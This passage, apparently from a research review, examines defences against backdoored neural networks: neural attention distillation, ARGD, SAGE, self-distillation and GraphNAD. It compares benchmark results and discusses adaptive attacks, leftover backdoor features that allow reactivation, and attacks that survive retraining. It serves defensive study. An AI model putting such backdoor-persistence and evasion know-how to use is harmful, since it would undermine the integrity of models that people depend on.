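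The encoder experiments support this reading. Han and colleagues compared six distillation losses on a student first trained from random weights on clean data. For BadEncoder, a loss on raw features left an average ASR of 15.94%, and the attention loss used by Li and colleagues left 15.27%, with nearly equal accuracy. When the student starts without a backdoor to retain, the large advantage of attention maps disappears.

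### The gradient argument and its limit

The gradient argument, that attention maps also train the backdoor neurons, holds only as far as those neurons respond to clean images. The derivative of the loss shows how much gradient they get. Let $F_{ij}$ be the student's activation in channel $i$ at position $j$, and let $a$ be the student's squared-sum map. Write $\hat a$ and $\hat t$ for the student's and teacher's maps after scaling to length one, and $c=\sum_j \hat a_j \hat t_j$ for their overlap. When the two maps differ,

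$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{NAD}}}{\partial F_{ij}} = 2F_{ij}\cdot\frac{c\,\hat a_j-\hat t_j}{L_{\text{NAD}}\,\|a\|_2}$$

The fraction is the same for every channel at a given position. Only the factor $2F_{ij}$ differs between channels.

In the 2 × 2 example from the previous section, the fraction for the bottom right corner is about 0.010. Channel 2 has an activation of 3 there, and its derivative is 0.060. Channel 1 has an activation of 0, so its derivative is exactly 0. If channel 1 had an activation of 0.1, its derivative would be 0.002, one thirtieth of channel 2's.

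A faint backdoor neuron therefore gets some gradient, whereas raw matching would give it none if the same neuron in the teacher were equally faint. But the gradient is small, and it can strengthen the backdoor, because the loss strengthens every active channel where the student's map is lower than the teacher's.

The choice of operator offers a rough test of whether the benefit comes from reaching faint backdoor neurons. With the unsquared sum, the factor $2F_{ij}$ becomes 1 for any positive activation, so a faint channel gets as strong a push as a dominant one. If reaching faint neurons were the source of the benefit, the unsquared sum should work better than the squared one. It worked slightly worse in the comparison by Li and colleagues, which proves little but doesn't support the argument.

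If a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, keeps a neuron's output at exactly zero on clean images, neither the classification loss nor the attention loss produces a gradient for the neuron's weights. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update, would reduce them by less than 1% over the whole run. Otherwise, the neuron changes only if earlier layers begin to activate it. Even if they don't, later layers may stop responding to it, which lowers the ASR but leaves the neuron intact. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that attackers can use such leftover features to reactivate a backdoor after an apparently successful repair.

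Researchers disagree about how inactive backdoor neurons are on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which introduced the baseline of that name, attributes the weakness of fine-tuning to backdoor neurons that stay inactive on clean data and so have gradients close to zero. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation and adds noise to the network's weights during fine-tuning. The noise is chosen to cause errors on clean images, so that the backdoor neurons activate without a trigger.

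In a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blend backdoor, Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the trigger changes their activation, then computed each neuron's gradient on a batch of 256 clean images. The gradients were tiny for all neurons, and about the same size for the backdoor neurons as for the others. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning, the weights had hardly changed and the attack success rate was still 82.22%.

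Weight changes also provide evidence that clean images alone contain some information about which neurons serve the backdoor. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares networks trained to forget clean images with networks trained to forget images that carry the trigger, and finds that the weight changes of individual neurons are positively correlated between the two.

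In these networks, then, the main problem is that fine-tuning on clean images barely changes any neuron, because the network already classifies those images correctly. It matters less that the images don't activate the backdoor neurons. An extra loss could help just by supplying a large gradient once the classification loss is near zero.

### Large updates and data augmentation

The early epochs of distillation fit this simpler account. The squared operators that Li and colleagues tried against BadNets almost halved clean accuracy in the first epoch and left an ASR below 2%. The unsquared ones cut accuracy only to 67–69% and left an ASR of 9% to 12%. The operators that lowered accuracy more in the first epoch also had the lower ASR after the fifth. The simpler account would also explain the pairing of two fine-tuned copies. The labels and the high learning rate move the student away from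 its starting point, and the heavily weighted attention loss then forces large corrections, which need not lead back to the same weights.

Large changes to the weights can remove a backdoor even without a teacher, as several results show. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Sha, He and colleagues repeatedly raised the learning rate to a high value and lowered it again. In a test where the user adapts a pre-trained network to CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs, while varying the learning rate reduced it to 9.6% within three epochs. However, Sha and colleagues assume far more clean data than a 5% clean set.

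Zhu and colleagues got an average attack success rate of 2.47% with 5% of the data. At each step, their method looks for nearby weights that raise the clean loss and computes the update there. This gives the backdoor neurons larger gradients, so their weights change more. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) likewise finds that fine-tuning on the clean loss alone leaves the network trapped in a "backdoor region", and recommends moving it further from its starting weights.

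*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor and that a large initial learning rate speeds this up. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many, so the theorem does not rule out the trap.

The learning rate alone does not explain the advantage of distillation, because Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuning baseline the same settings. The baseline lacks the attention loss, whose weight $\beta$ multiplies the size of the updates. A useful control would be an equally strong loss with an uninformative target, such as the attention maps of a different image. If the ASR fell as far as it does with the teacher's maps, the teacher's attention would matter mainly for keeping the network accurate.

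Data augmentation may explain why the teacher is partly clean to begin with. Li and colleagues suggest that random crops leave black strips along the edges of an image, and that these strips resemble the BadNets checkerboard closely enough for the network to unlearn it. Fine-tuning left a high ASR for the centre trigger, which seems to support this, since the strips never reach the centre. But when they made the same trigger fainter, fine-tuning left an ASR of only 8% to 13%, so the trigger's position cannot fully explain the high ASR.

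They conclude that augmentation helps only when the altered images look like the trigger, but their own test of Cutout fits this poorly. Cutout, which blanks out a small square, lowered the ASR of Blend to 15.30%, better than the 36.60% of the full fine-tuning baseline, even though Blend's trigger looks nothing like a blanked square. With Cutout, SIG's ASR stayed at 99.95%, while the full baseline reduced it to 9.18%.

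## Variants that match relations between layers or need no separate teacher

Some later variants of neural attention distillation also compare how activity changes from layer to layer. Others make parts of the backdoored network teach each other, so they need no separate teacher.

### Attention relation graphs

Xia and colleagues argue that matching maps layer by layer leaves out how a network turns one map into the next, and that this limits the method when clean data are scarce. Their alternative, attention relation graph distillation (ARGD), again uses a fine-tuned copy as the teacher.

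For every image, ARGD describes each network as a small graph. The nodes are attention maps from different layers, which Xia and colleagues call attention features of different orders. The map $A^i$ of layer $i$ is the mean of the squared activations over the layer's channels. An edge joins every pair of nodes, and its weight is the distance between the two maps:

$$E^{ij} = \big\| \Gamma(A^i) - \Gamma(A^j) \big\|_2$$

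The function $\Gamma$ brings both maps to the same size, since the layers of an image network usually have grids of different sizes. Xia and colleagues call the edge weight a similarity, but under this formula a large weight means the maps differ.

Three losses align the student's graph with the teacher's. The node loss is the original attention loss, averaged over the $k$ layers. The edge loss is the average squared difference between corresponding edge weights:

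$$L_{\text{edge}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \big(E^{ij}_T - E^{ij}_S\big)^2$$

The embedding loss compares every layer of the teacher with every layer of the student:

$$L_{\text{emb}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_{ij}\, \big\| \Gamma(A^i_T) - \Gamma(A^j_S) \big\|_2$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ should reflect how closely the student's layer $j$ is related to the teacher's layer $i$. To compute it, ARGD shrinks each map by average pooling and turns it into a short vector, the embedding, with a linear layer and an activation function. It then scores each pair of vectors using another matrix and applies a softmax to the scores for each student layer, so that the layer's weights add up to one.

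The total loss is the cross-entropy on the correct labels plus these three terms, each with a weight of one. The defender therefore does not have to choose $\beta$, which is an advantage because the useful range of $\beta$ can be narrow.

### A graph with three nodes

Suppose three layers each produce a 2 × 2 map in which only the top left and bottom right positions are active. The pairs below give the values at those two positions.

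| Layer | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 0) | (0, 4) |

The teacher's and student's maps match in the first two layers. In the third, the teacher is active in the top left and the student in the bottom right. Scaled to length one, their third-layer maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. The node loss is a third of that distance, about 0.47.

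The edges are:

| Edge | Teacher | Student | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The edge loss is 8/3, or about 2.67. The embedding loss depends on the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. If each student layer spreads its weight evenly over the teacher's three layers, the loss is 10.40, and even an exact copy of the teacher would have a loss of 8. If each student layer puts all its weight on the matching teacher layer, the loss is 7.21 for this student and zero for an exact copy.

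Unlike the node loss, the edge loss also constrains how strongly each layer responds. Suppose the student's third map is (12, 0), with activity in the right place but twice as strong as the teacher's. The node loss is now zero because of the scaling, while the edge loss rises to 19.8.

The edges cannot replace the nodes, however. If the student had the teacher's maps with the two positions swapped in every layer, all its edges would match the teacher's, so the edge loss would be zero even though the student's activity was in the wrong places.

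### Six attacks and the 94.85%

Xia and colleagues ran the six attacks from BadNets to Refool on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-16-1 network and 5% of the training data as the clean set. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, neural attention distillation | ASR, ARGD | Clean accuracy, neural attention distillation | Clean accuracy, ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
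| BadNets | 100 | 4.56 | 3.29 | 2.10 | 77.98 | 79.81 |
| Trojan | 99.81 | 3.57 | 2.91 | 1.97 | 77.03 | 79.60 |
| Blend | 79.42 | 3.08 | 2.33 | 0.12 | 79.09 | 80.47 |
| SIG | 99.98 | 9.12 | 11.78 | 1.83 | 79.63 | 80.56 |
| Clean-label | 45.94 | 11.42 | 9.56 | 5.32 | 79.66 | 80.18 |
| Refool | 100 | 5.96 | 4.02 | 3.12 | 80.87 | 81.67 |
| Average | 87.53 | 6.29 | 5.70 | 2.41 | 79.04 | 80.38 |

The 3.29% for BadNets may be a misprint, since 3.62% would fit both the average and the improvement that Xia and colleagues report.

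The headline claim for ARGD is that it reduces the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 94.85% relative to neural attention distillation. That figure comes from the Blend attack alone, where the ASR fell by 2.21 percentage points, from 2.33% to 0.12%. At a clean accuracy of 79.09%, ordinary mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 2.3%, so neural attention distillation may already have removed the backdoor. The result for SIG is more persuasive, because neural attention distillation left an ASR of 11.78%, well above what ordinary mistakes would produce. On average, ARGD lowered the ASR from 5.70% to 2.41%, which is 3.29 points or a relative reduction of 58%.

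These backdoors were also easy to remove. Plain fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 6.29%, compared with 37.36% in Li and colleagues' experiments. The clean-label backdoor worked on fewer than half of the images even before any defence. How ARGD would perform against backdoors that resist fine-tuning is still unknown.

In the ablation, Xia and colleagues added the losses one at a time:

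| Losses | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| With node loss | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| With node and edge losses | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| With all three | 2.41% | 80.38% |

The edge loss accounts for most of the gain. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the relations between layers, but the edges also constrain the strength of activity, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects. A control could match the total activity of each layer without comparing layers.

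### With less clean data

ARGD's advantage is clearest when the clean set is very small. Each cell gives the average ASR, followed by clean accuracy.

| Clean data | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.78% / 76.04% | 6.38% / 64.06% | 3.58% / 76.57% |
| 5% | 6.29% / 79.31% | 5.70% / 79.04% | 2.41% / 80.38% |
| 10% | 6.66% / 80.75% | 5.18% / 80.69% | 3.01% / 81.21% |
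| 20% | 4.38% / 82.17% | 3.91% / 82.31% | 2.64% / 82.52% |

With 1% of the data, or 500 images, neural attention distillation reduced clean accuracy by 17.6 points and ARGD reduced it by 5.1. Li and colleagues had earlier reported a smaller loss for neural attention distillation at this size, 4.69 points, but a higher ASR of 35.93%. A larger $\beta$ in the later tests could explain both differences. If so, part of ARGD's advantage at 1% comes from a badly chosen $\beta$ for neural attention distillation. Plain fine-tuning on these 500 images kept nearly as much accuracy as ARGD and left an ASR about four points higher.

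ARGD also outperformed neural attention distillation when the teachers were poor. Xia and colleagues trained four new networks on the clean set, with accuracies of 62% to 69%, and used them as teachers against the clean-label attack. The ARGD students reached 71% to 76% accuracy, about ten points higher than the neural attention distillation students, and had a lower ASR in all four cases. A fine-tuned copy still gave the best accuracy, at 80.18%.

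### Layers as teachers

ARGD still needs a separate teacher. *Redeem Myself* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes that need with a method called SAGE, which is unrelated to the 2026 data-cleaning method of the same name. SAGE uses self-attention distillation, in which some layers of the backdoored network supply the attention targets for others. "Self-attention" here refers to the network being guided by its own attention maps, not to the self-attention of transformers.

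Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, describe SAGE as using benign shallow layers, those nearest the input, as teachers to guide the repair of harmful deep layers. The method therefore assumes that the backdoor does most of its damage in the deep layers. This is plausible for convolutional networks, whose early layers tend to detect simple features, such as edges and colours, that many classes share. Gu and colleagues also found trigger-specific neurons in the last convolutional layer, which fits this assumption.

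A deep layer cannot simply copy a shallow one, because the deep layer has to separate the classes. Gong and colleagues adjust the learning rate during the repair by tracking accuracy on clean samples, which the defender can measure. They compared SAGE with six defences against eight attacks on four datasets. SAGE reduced the ASR by as much as 90%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 3%. The 90% is a maximum, like the 94.85% for ARGD, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a typical attack.

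Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, reverse the direction and let the deepest part of the network teach the shallow parts. They divide a convolutional network into sections and attach a branch after each shallow section. A branch contains an attention module, a layer that adjusts the size of the features, and a small classifier. Training minimises two kinds of loss on the clean set:

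- the cross-entropy of every classifier, with more weight on the deeper ones
- the distance between each branch's attention map and the map of the deepest section, after scaling both to length one

The defender then removes the branches, so the repaired network has its original structure.

An optional second stage uses the suspect training data without its labels. The network classifies a slightly altered version of each image, and if its confidence exceeds a threshold, the predicted class becomes the label for a heavily altered version of the same image. This recovers useful training images from a poisoned dataset, but a defender who received only the finished network usually doesn't have that dataset.

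Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested both stages on PreAct-ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. LF is the low-frequency attack, and ATTEQ-NN adapts its trigger's position to the dataset. The first five rows and the average give the ASR in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | Self-distillation | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.20 | 1.29 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
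| Blend | 99.76 | 94.14 | 48.14 | 8.42 | 0.97 |
| LF | 99.05 | 93.57 | 75.47 | 3.79 | 0.57 |
| ATTEQ-NN | 99.63 | 99.47 | 99.27 | 8.41 | 6.74 |
| WaNet | 90.52 | 14.65 | 22.98 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| Average ASR | 97.03 | 60.62 | 49.49 | 4.49 | 1.89 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.77 | 90.75 | 90.25 | 90.04 | 95.20 |

This is a harder test than ARGD's, since fine-tuning left three of the five backdoors almost intact. Self-distillation removed most of each backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. On ResNet-50, a larger network, with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the ASR after self-distillation was between 0.48% and 6.43% for four attacks. Clean accuracy in that setting fell by 2 to 10 points, compared with 14 to 26 points for neural attention distillation. Even with 0.5% of the training data, or 250 images for CIFAR-10, the average ASR stayed below 10%.

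The second stage works only after the first, self-distillation. Without self-distillation, the ASR was 99.93% for Blend and 99.36% for ATTEQ-NN. A likely reason is that a network with an active backdoor confidently assigns the target class to images with the trigger, which recreates the attacker's labels. Once self-distillation had weakened the backdoor, the share of poisoned images mattered little. For BadNets, Blend and LF, the ASR stayed at or below 1.21% even when three quarters of the unlabelled images were poisoned.

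SAGE and this method teach in opposite directions, and the inventors of each report success. This casts doubt on whether the part of the network that teaches has to be cleaner than the part it teaches. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues don't compare their method with SAGE. They suggest that the branches supply extra neurons that help detect the backdoor.

The attention loss may be a minor part of their method. Its weight is 0.03 and the distance cannot exceed 1.41, so each branch adds at most 0.04 to the total loss. The new classifiers, by contrast, start with a large cross-entropy and send strong gradients into the shallow layers. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning fails because it barely changes the weights. The ablation removes all of the self-distillation at once, so it cannot show whether branches trained on labels alone would do as well.

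### Attention on graphs

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, for example a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each layer updates every node's activations using those of its neighbours. An attacker can insert a small group of connected nodes as the trigger. A graph has no grid of positions, so the usual attention map has no direct counterpart.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues first tried matching the network's internal activations directly. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, with 5% clean data, this left an attack success rate of 41.08% for their default architecture, hardly better than the 42.45% after fine-tuning. The student already matched its teacher closely on clean inputs, as probably happens in image networks too.

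Their method, GraphNAD, uses a map with one value per node. For node $v$ in layer $l$, with $d_v$ neighbours and activations $F^l_{i,v}$ in channel $i$, the value is

$$\mathcal{A}^p(F^l)_v = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_{i,v}|^p$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node in the graph. If one node has four neighbours and another has one, and both are equally active, the first gets four times the value of the second. The teacher and the student process the same graph, so the factor is the same for both networks. It only makes a mismatch at a well-connected node count for more. As in image networks, $p=2$ gave the best results overall. The loss then compares the two maps in the usual way.

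GraphNAD also matches relations between layers, but differently from ARGD. For two layers $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\|F^i - F^j\|_2}$$

from the activations themselves, without forming attention maps. ARGD keeps the size of the difference between two layers and discards its direction. GraphNAD keeps the direction and discards the size.

GraphNAD treats the teacher's and student's $R^{ij}$ as distributions of values and compares them using the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. This distance takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so the method projects the values onto lines and compares the projections. The total loss is the sum of the cross-entropy, the attention loss and this relation loss, with equal weights in the main tests.

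Zhang, Sun and colleagues used three attacks on four datasets and gave the defender 3% of the data, which is between 33 and 150 graphs. These are the averages over the three attacks:

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 78.18% | 1.48% | 71.61% | 71.13% |
| COLLAB | 83.77% | 0.57% | 79.89% | 75.57% |
| AIDS | 86.12% | 0.62% | 98.44% | 98.45% |
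| Fingerprint | 96.93% | 1.77% | 61.00% | 59.40% |

The highest ASR in the twelve cases was 3.48%, and the largest loss of accuracy was 5.7 points, on COLLAB. The ASR stayed below 7% with three other architectures and below 10% with only 1% of the data.

In the ablation, training without either loss left an attack success rate of 38.66%. The relation loss alone reduced it to 10.31%, the attention loss alone to 3.61%, and both together to 0.62%. So the attention map accounts for most of the reduction here, whereas in ARGD the edges did. The ablation doesn't test the map without the factor for the number of neighbours, so its effect is unknown.

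Comparisons between settings rest on very few graphs. In the PROTEINS tests of $p$ and of different layer pairs, all the ASR values are close to multiples of 1.5%, as expected with about 67 test graphs. For one attack, the ASR was 1.47% after matching all pairs of layers and 2.94% after matching only neighbouring layers, a difference of one graph.

The clean graphs don't have to come from the original dataset. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues repaired the AIDS networks with graphs from two other public datasets, the ASR was 18.04% and 8.24% for one attack and at most 1.04% for the others. But clean accuracy was 81% to 96%, down from 97% to 99% with the original data. They also tested an attacker who knows the defence and adds the attention loss when training the trigger. GraphNAD still reduced the ASR to at most 7.86%, but accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB.

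The design suits networks with about three layers, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that it may do worse with fewer. They leave open how to adapt it to classifying single nodes.

### Other sources of a teacher

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. A malicious client can insert a backdoor through its updates. In *SPFL* (2023), each honest client keeps a purified local model from earlier rounds and uses it as the teacher for the new combined model, instead of using a fine-tuned copy or a part of the current model. The client trains the combined model with a task loss, a distillation loss and an attention loss.

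Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) apply self-distillation to text-to-image models. Their method erases the association between a text trigger and the attacker's output by using cross-attention, the mechanism that links words in the prompt to regions of the image. Because the method erases a particular association, the defender presumably has to know the trigger, which the other methods don't require.

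| Method | Teacher | Signal matched | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention distillation | Fine-tuned copy | Attention map of each layer | Clean set, usually 5% |
| ARGD | Fine-tuned copy | Attention maps, and distances between maps of different layers | Clean set, tested from 1% |
| SAGE (Gong and colleagues) | Shallow layers of the same network | Attention maps at different depths | Small clean set |
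| *From Toxic to Trustworthy* | Deepest section of the same network | Attention maps of the branches | Clean set, tested from 0.5%; unlabelled training data for the second stage |
| GraphNAD | Fine-tuned copy | One value per node, and direction of change between layers | Clean graphs, tested from 1% |
| *SPFL* | Client's own earlier purified model | Model outputs and attention | The client's local data |
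| Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues | The same image generator | Cross-attention between prompt and image | Probably the trigger |

### Transformers

Most of these methods assume a convolutional network. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defences that work well on these networks do much worse on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence. *Megatron* (2024), a study of an attack on vision transformers, listed only two defences designed specifically for them and had to adapt others, including SAGE, for further tests.

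A transformer's attention weights determine how much each patch draws on every other patch, whereas an attention map in Li and colleagues' sense is a sum over channels and contains no such weights. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) notes this difference in a test on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model's language part has no convolutional feature maps to sum, so the experimenters adapted neural attention distillation to the vision encoder only.

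The ASR fell from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, fell from 60.45 to 57.17. These results come from one attack on one model, and the repair could not directly change any of the backdoor in the model's language part.

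## Results in independent benchmarks and adaptive tests

Li and colleagues reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 7.22% after neural attention distillation. Three other groups later also ran the method on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, as a baseline for their own defences, and two of them got much worse results. The last two columns give the average ASR.

| Study | Network | Attacks | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation |
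|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 6 | 37.36% | 7.22% |
| Xia and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 6 | 6.29% | 5.70% |
| Zhu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10 | 38.81% | 23.69% |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5 | 60.62% | 49.49% |

Distillation beat plain fine-tuning every time, though by less than a point in the second study. After distillation, the average attack success rate (ASR) was below 10% on the small network but not on the larger one. The attacks and training settings also differed between the two networks, so these averages don't show which change caused the difference.

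### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is the closest thing to a neutral test, since it runs many attacks and defences under one protocol. In the 2022 edition, Wu and colleagues tested eight attacks against nine defences on five networks. The 2024 edition contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and Wu and colleagues evaluated 12 attacks against 16 defences on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Both editions use four image datasets and five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10% of the training images. Fine-tuning and attention distillation use 5% of the training data as their clean set.

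Wu, Chen and colleagues keep each defence's settings the same for every attack. In the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, they list three values of $\beta$ for attention distillation (500, 1,000 and 1,000), which they took from the method's public code. They did not tune the settings because searching every setting of every method would take too much computation, and the results would mean little in practice, since a defender has no rule for finding the best values. They also consider sensitivity to settings part of a method's performance.

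Zhu and colleagues used these defaults, so their averages in the table above show what the method does without tuning.

To combine ASR and clean accuracy in one number, the 2024 edition uses the defence effectiveness rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Attention distillation scores 0.95 and fine-tuning 0.79 using the averages reported by Li and colleagues, and 0.74 and 0.68 using those of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. In the 2024 edition, most defences scored well against BadNets, but their scores against Blend were low on all four datasets.

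BackdoorBench also measures robust accuracy, the share of images with the trigger that the network classifies correctly. A network may stop predicting the target class but still give a wrong answer, an error that the ASR does not count. Wu and colleagues found that, across defences, these errors were least common on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and most common on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Results from CIFAR-10 therefore give a favourable picture of how accurately a repaired network classifies images with the trigger.

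### Poisoning rate

Wu and colleagues found that more heavily poisoned networks are harder to repair only up to a point. As the poisoning rate grows, the ASR after fine-tuning or attention distillation first rises and then falls sharply.

They suggest that the network's fit to the clean data explains this. For the clean-label attack, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean set correctly when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but only 92% when 10% were. At the 10% rate, training on the clean set has more errors to correct, so it changes the weights more, which also damages the backdoor.

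When Wu and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments with five random seeds, the rise and fall appeared again, but only on some networks. Against BadNets, the ASR after attention distillation rose and then fell on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large, but kept rising on DenseNet-161.

Li and colleagues worked near the upper end of this range. They poisoned 10% of the images for BadNets and Blend, 8% for the clean-label attack, SIG and Refool, and 5% for the Trojan attack. Distillation worked worst against the Trojan attack, which had the lowest poisoning rate. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that lower rates would have given worse results.

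### Blend in two studies

Among the attacks that both Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested, the results differ most for Blend on CIFAR-10. The right-hand column lists BackdoorBench's published defaults with Zhu and colleagues' results.

| | Li and colleagues | BackdoorBench defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-16-1, 64 channels in the last group | PreAct-ResNet18, 512 channels in the last layer |
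| Clean accuracy | 84.95% with the backdoor | 93.90% for a network without one |
| Trigger | Random noise, blended in at 20% | A cartoon picture, blended in at 20% |
| $\beta$ | Chosen for this attack | 500, 1,000 and 1,000 for all attacks |
| Training the teacher | 10 epochs, about 400 updates | 10 epochs, about 100 updates |
| Distillation | 10 epochs, about 400 updates | 100 epochs, about 1,000 updates |
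| ASR after fine-tuning | 36.60% | 82.22% |
| ASR after distillation | 4.04% | 55.04% |

Most of the gap already exists after fine-tuning, when the ASR in the right-hand column is 46 points higher, compared with 51 points higher after distillation. Distillation lowered the ASR by a further 33 points in one study and 27 in the other, so its contribution was fairly similar. The second backdoor was harder to remove by any training on clean images, and the choice of $\beta$ probably explains only part of the difference.

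A likely cause is that the larger network fits its clean set better, so fine-tuning has little to correct. The teacher may also keep more of the backdoor because BackdoorBench uses batches of 256 images instead of 64, which gives it only a quarter as many updates in its ten epochs. The student then trains for much longer, although Li and colleagues saw students overfit to a partly cleaned teacher within 20 epochs.

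The learning rate schedules also differ. BackdoorBench lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve, while Li and colleagues use a steep schedule that concentrates the change in the first epochs.

Augmentation could explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues augmented the images during the repair, and in their tests Cutout alone removed most of the Blend backdoor. Wu and colleagues trained the networks for the 2022 edition without augmentation. If the repairs also ran without it, fine-tuning and distillation both lacked a technique that works well against this trigger.

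In the search over $\beta$ in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, attention distillation worked well against Blend on ResNet-18, a network of similar size, so network size alone does not determine how well the defense works.

### Tuning, and who runs the baseline

A grid search in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) shows that a single weight for the attention loss works poorly across different attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

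| Weight | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.1 / 0.2 | 96.9 / 99.9 | 97.2 / 67.8 | 97.3 / 93.6 |
| 2,000 | 93.5 / 0 | 96.2 / 99.3 | 96.7 / 70.9 | 95.5 / 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 19.7 / 0 | 96.2 / 99.1 | 96.5 / 47.1 | 93.6 / 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 / 0 | 93.3 / 62.4 | 78.1 / 2.4 | 7.1 / 0 |
| 7,500 | 5.7 / 1.2 | 55.7 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 0 | 4.3 / 0 |

A distillation weight of 500 is enough to remove the BadNets backdoor, but the others remain active. A weight of 2,000 also removes Refool, but a slightly larger one destroys the network with the BadNets backdoor. No tested weight removes Blend without unacceptable damage to the network. Wu and colleagues found the same conflict on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, where weak distillation did not reduce the ASR of Blend and strong distillation severely damaged clean accuracy.

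Whoever chooses the weight therefore has a large influence on the result, and in most of these studies that is someone with a competing method. Tuning a new defence carefully but running attention distillation at its default settings will make the older method look worse than it is. The choice of attacks can have the same effect, because a backdoor that the baseline already removes leaves no room for improvement.

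The two grid searches have the opposite bias. They use the ASR to select the best result, which makes attention distillation look better than it would be in use. BackdoorBench avoids both problems by fixing the settings in advance, but it isn't fully independent either. Zhu and Wei, who co-wrote its 2024 edition, also developed sharpness-aware fine-tuning, a competing method.

### All-target and adaptive tests

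Li and colleagues ran two further tests, one on an all-target attack and one on an adaptive attack. In the all-target test, distillation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 79% to 9.7%. This attack makes the network label each image as the class after its true one, so it succeeds only if the network first recognises the true class. The networks in these experiments classified 81% to 86% of clean images correctly, so 79% is close to the highest ASR this attack could achieve. Ordinary mistakes at 81% accuracy would produce an ASR of about 2%, so distillation removed most of the backdoor but apparently not all of it.

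The adaptive test assumes an attacker who knows that the defence compares where the networks are active. A trigger in the corner causes activity where clean images cause little, so Li and colleagues moved it to the centre, where most CIFAR-10 objects are, and tested it at four strengths. Distillation reduced the attack success rate to below 6% at every strength, including full strength, at which fine-tuning had failed. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82–83% to between 78.91% and 80.41%.

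This attacker only moves and fades the trigger, and Li and colleagues leave more advanced adaptive attacks to later work. The GraphNAD experiments tested a more advanced attacker, which included the attention loss when training the trigger. The repair still removed most of the backdoor, but those were small graph networks, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

### Later attacks

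Later attack papers have included attention distillation among the defences they test against. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), it reduced the ASR only slightly. The paper tentatively attributes this to its backdoored network differing little from a healthy one. If so, a fine-tuned teacher would have little to correct, because the method relies on useful differences between teacher and student.

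*HAMLOCK* (2025) divides the attack between the network and the hardware that runs it. After attention distillation, two variants kept an attack success rate of 100%, and a third lost about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. This shows a limit of every defence that only retrains weights, because retraining cannot change the hardware.

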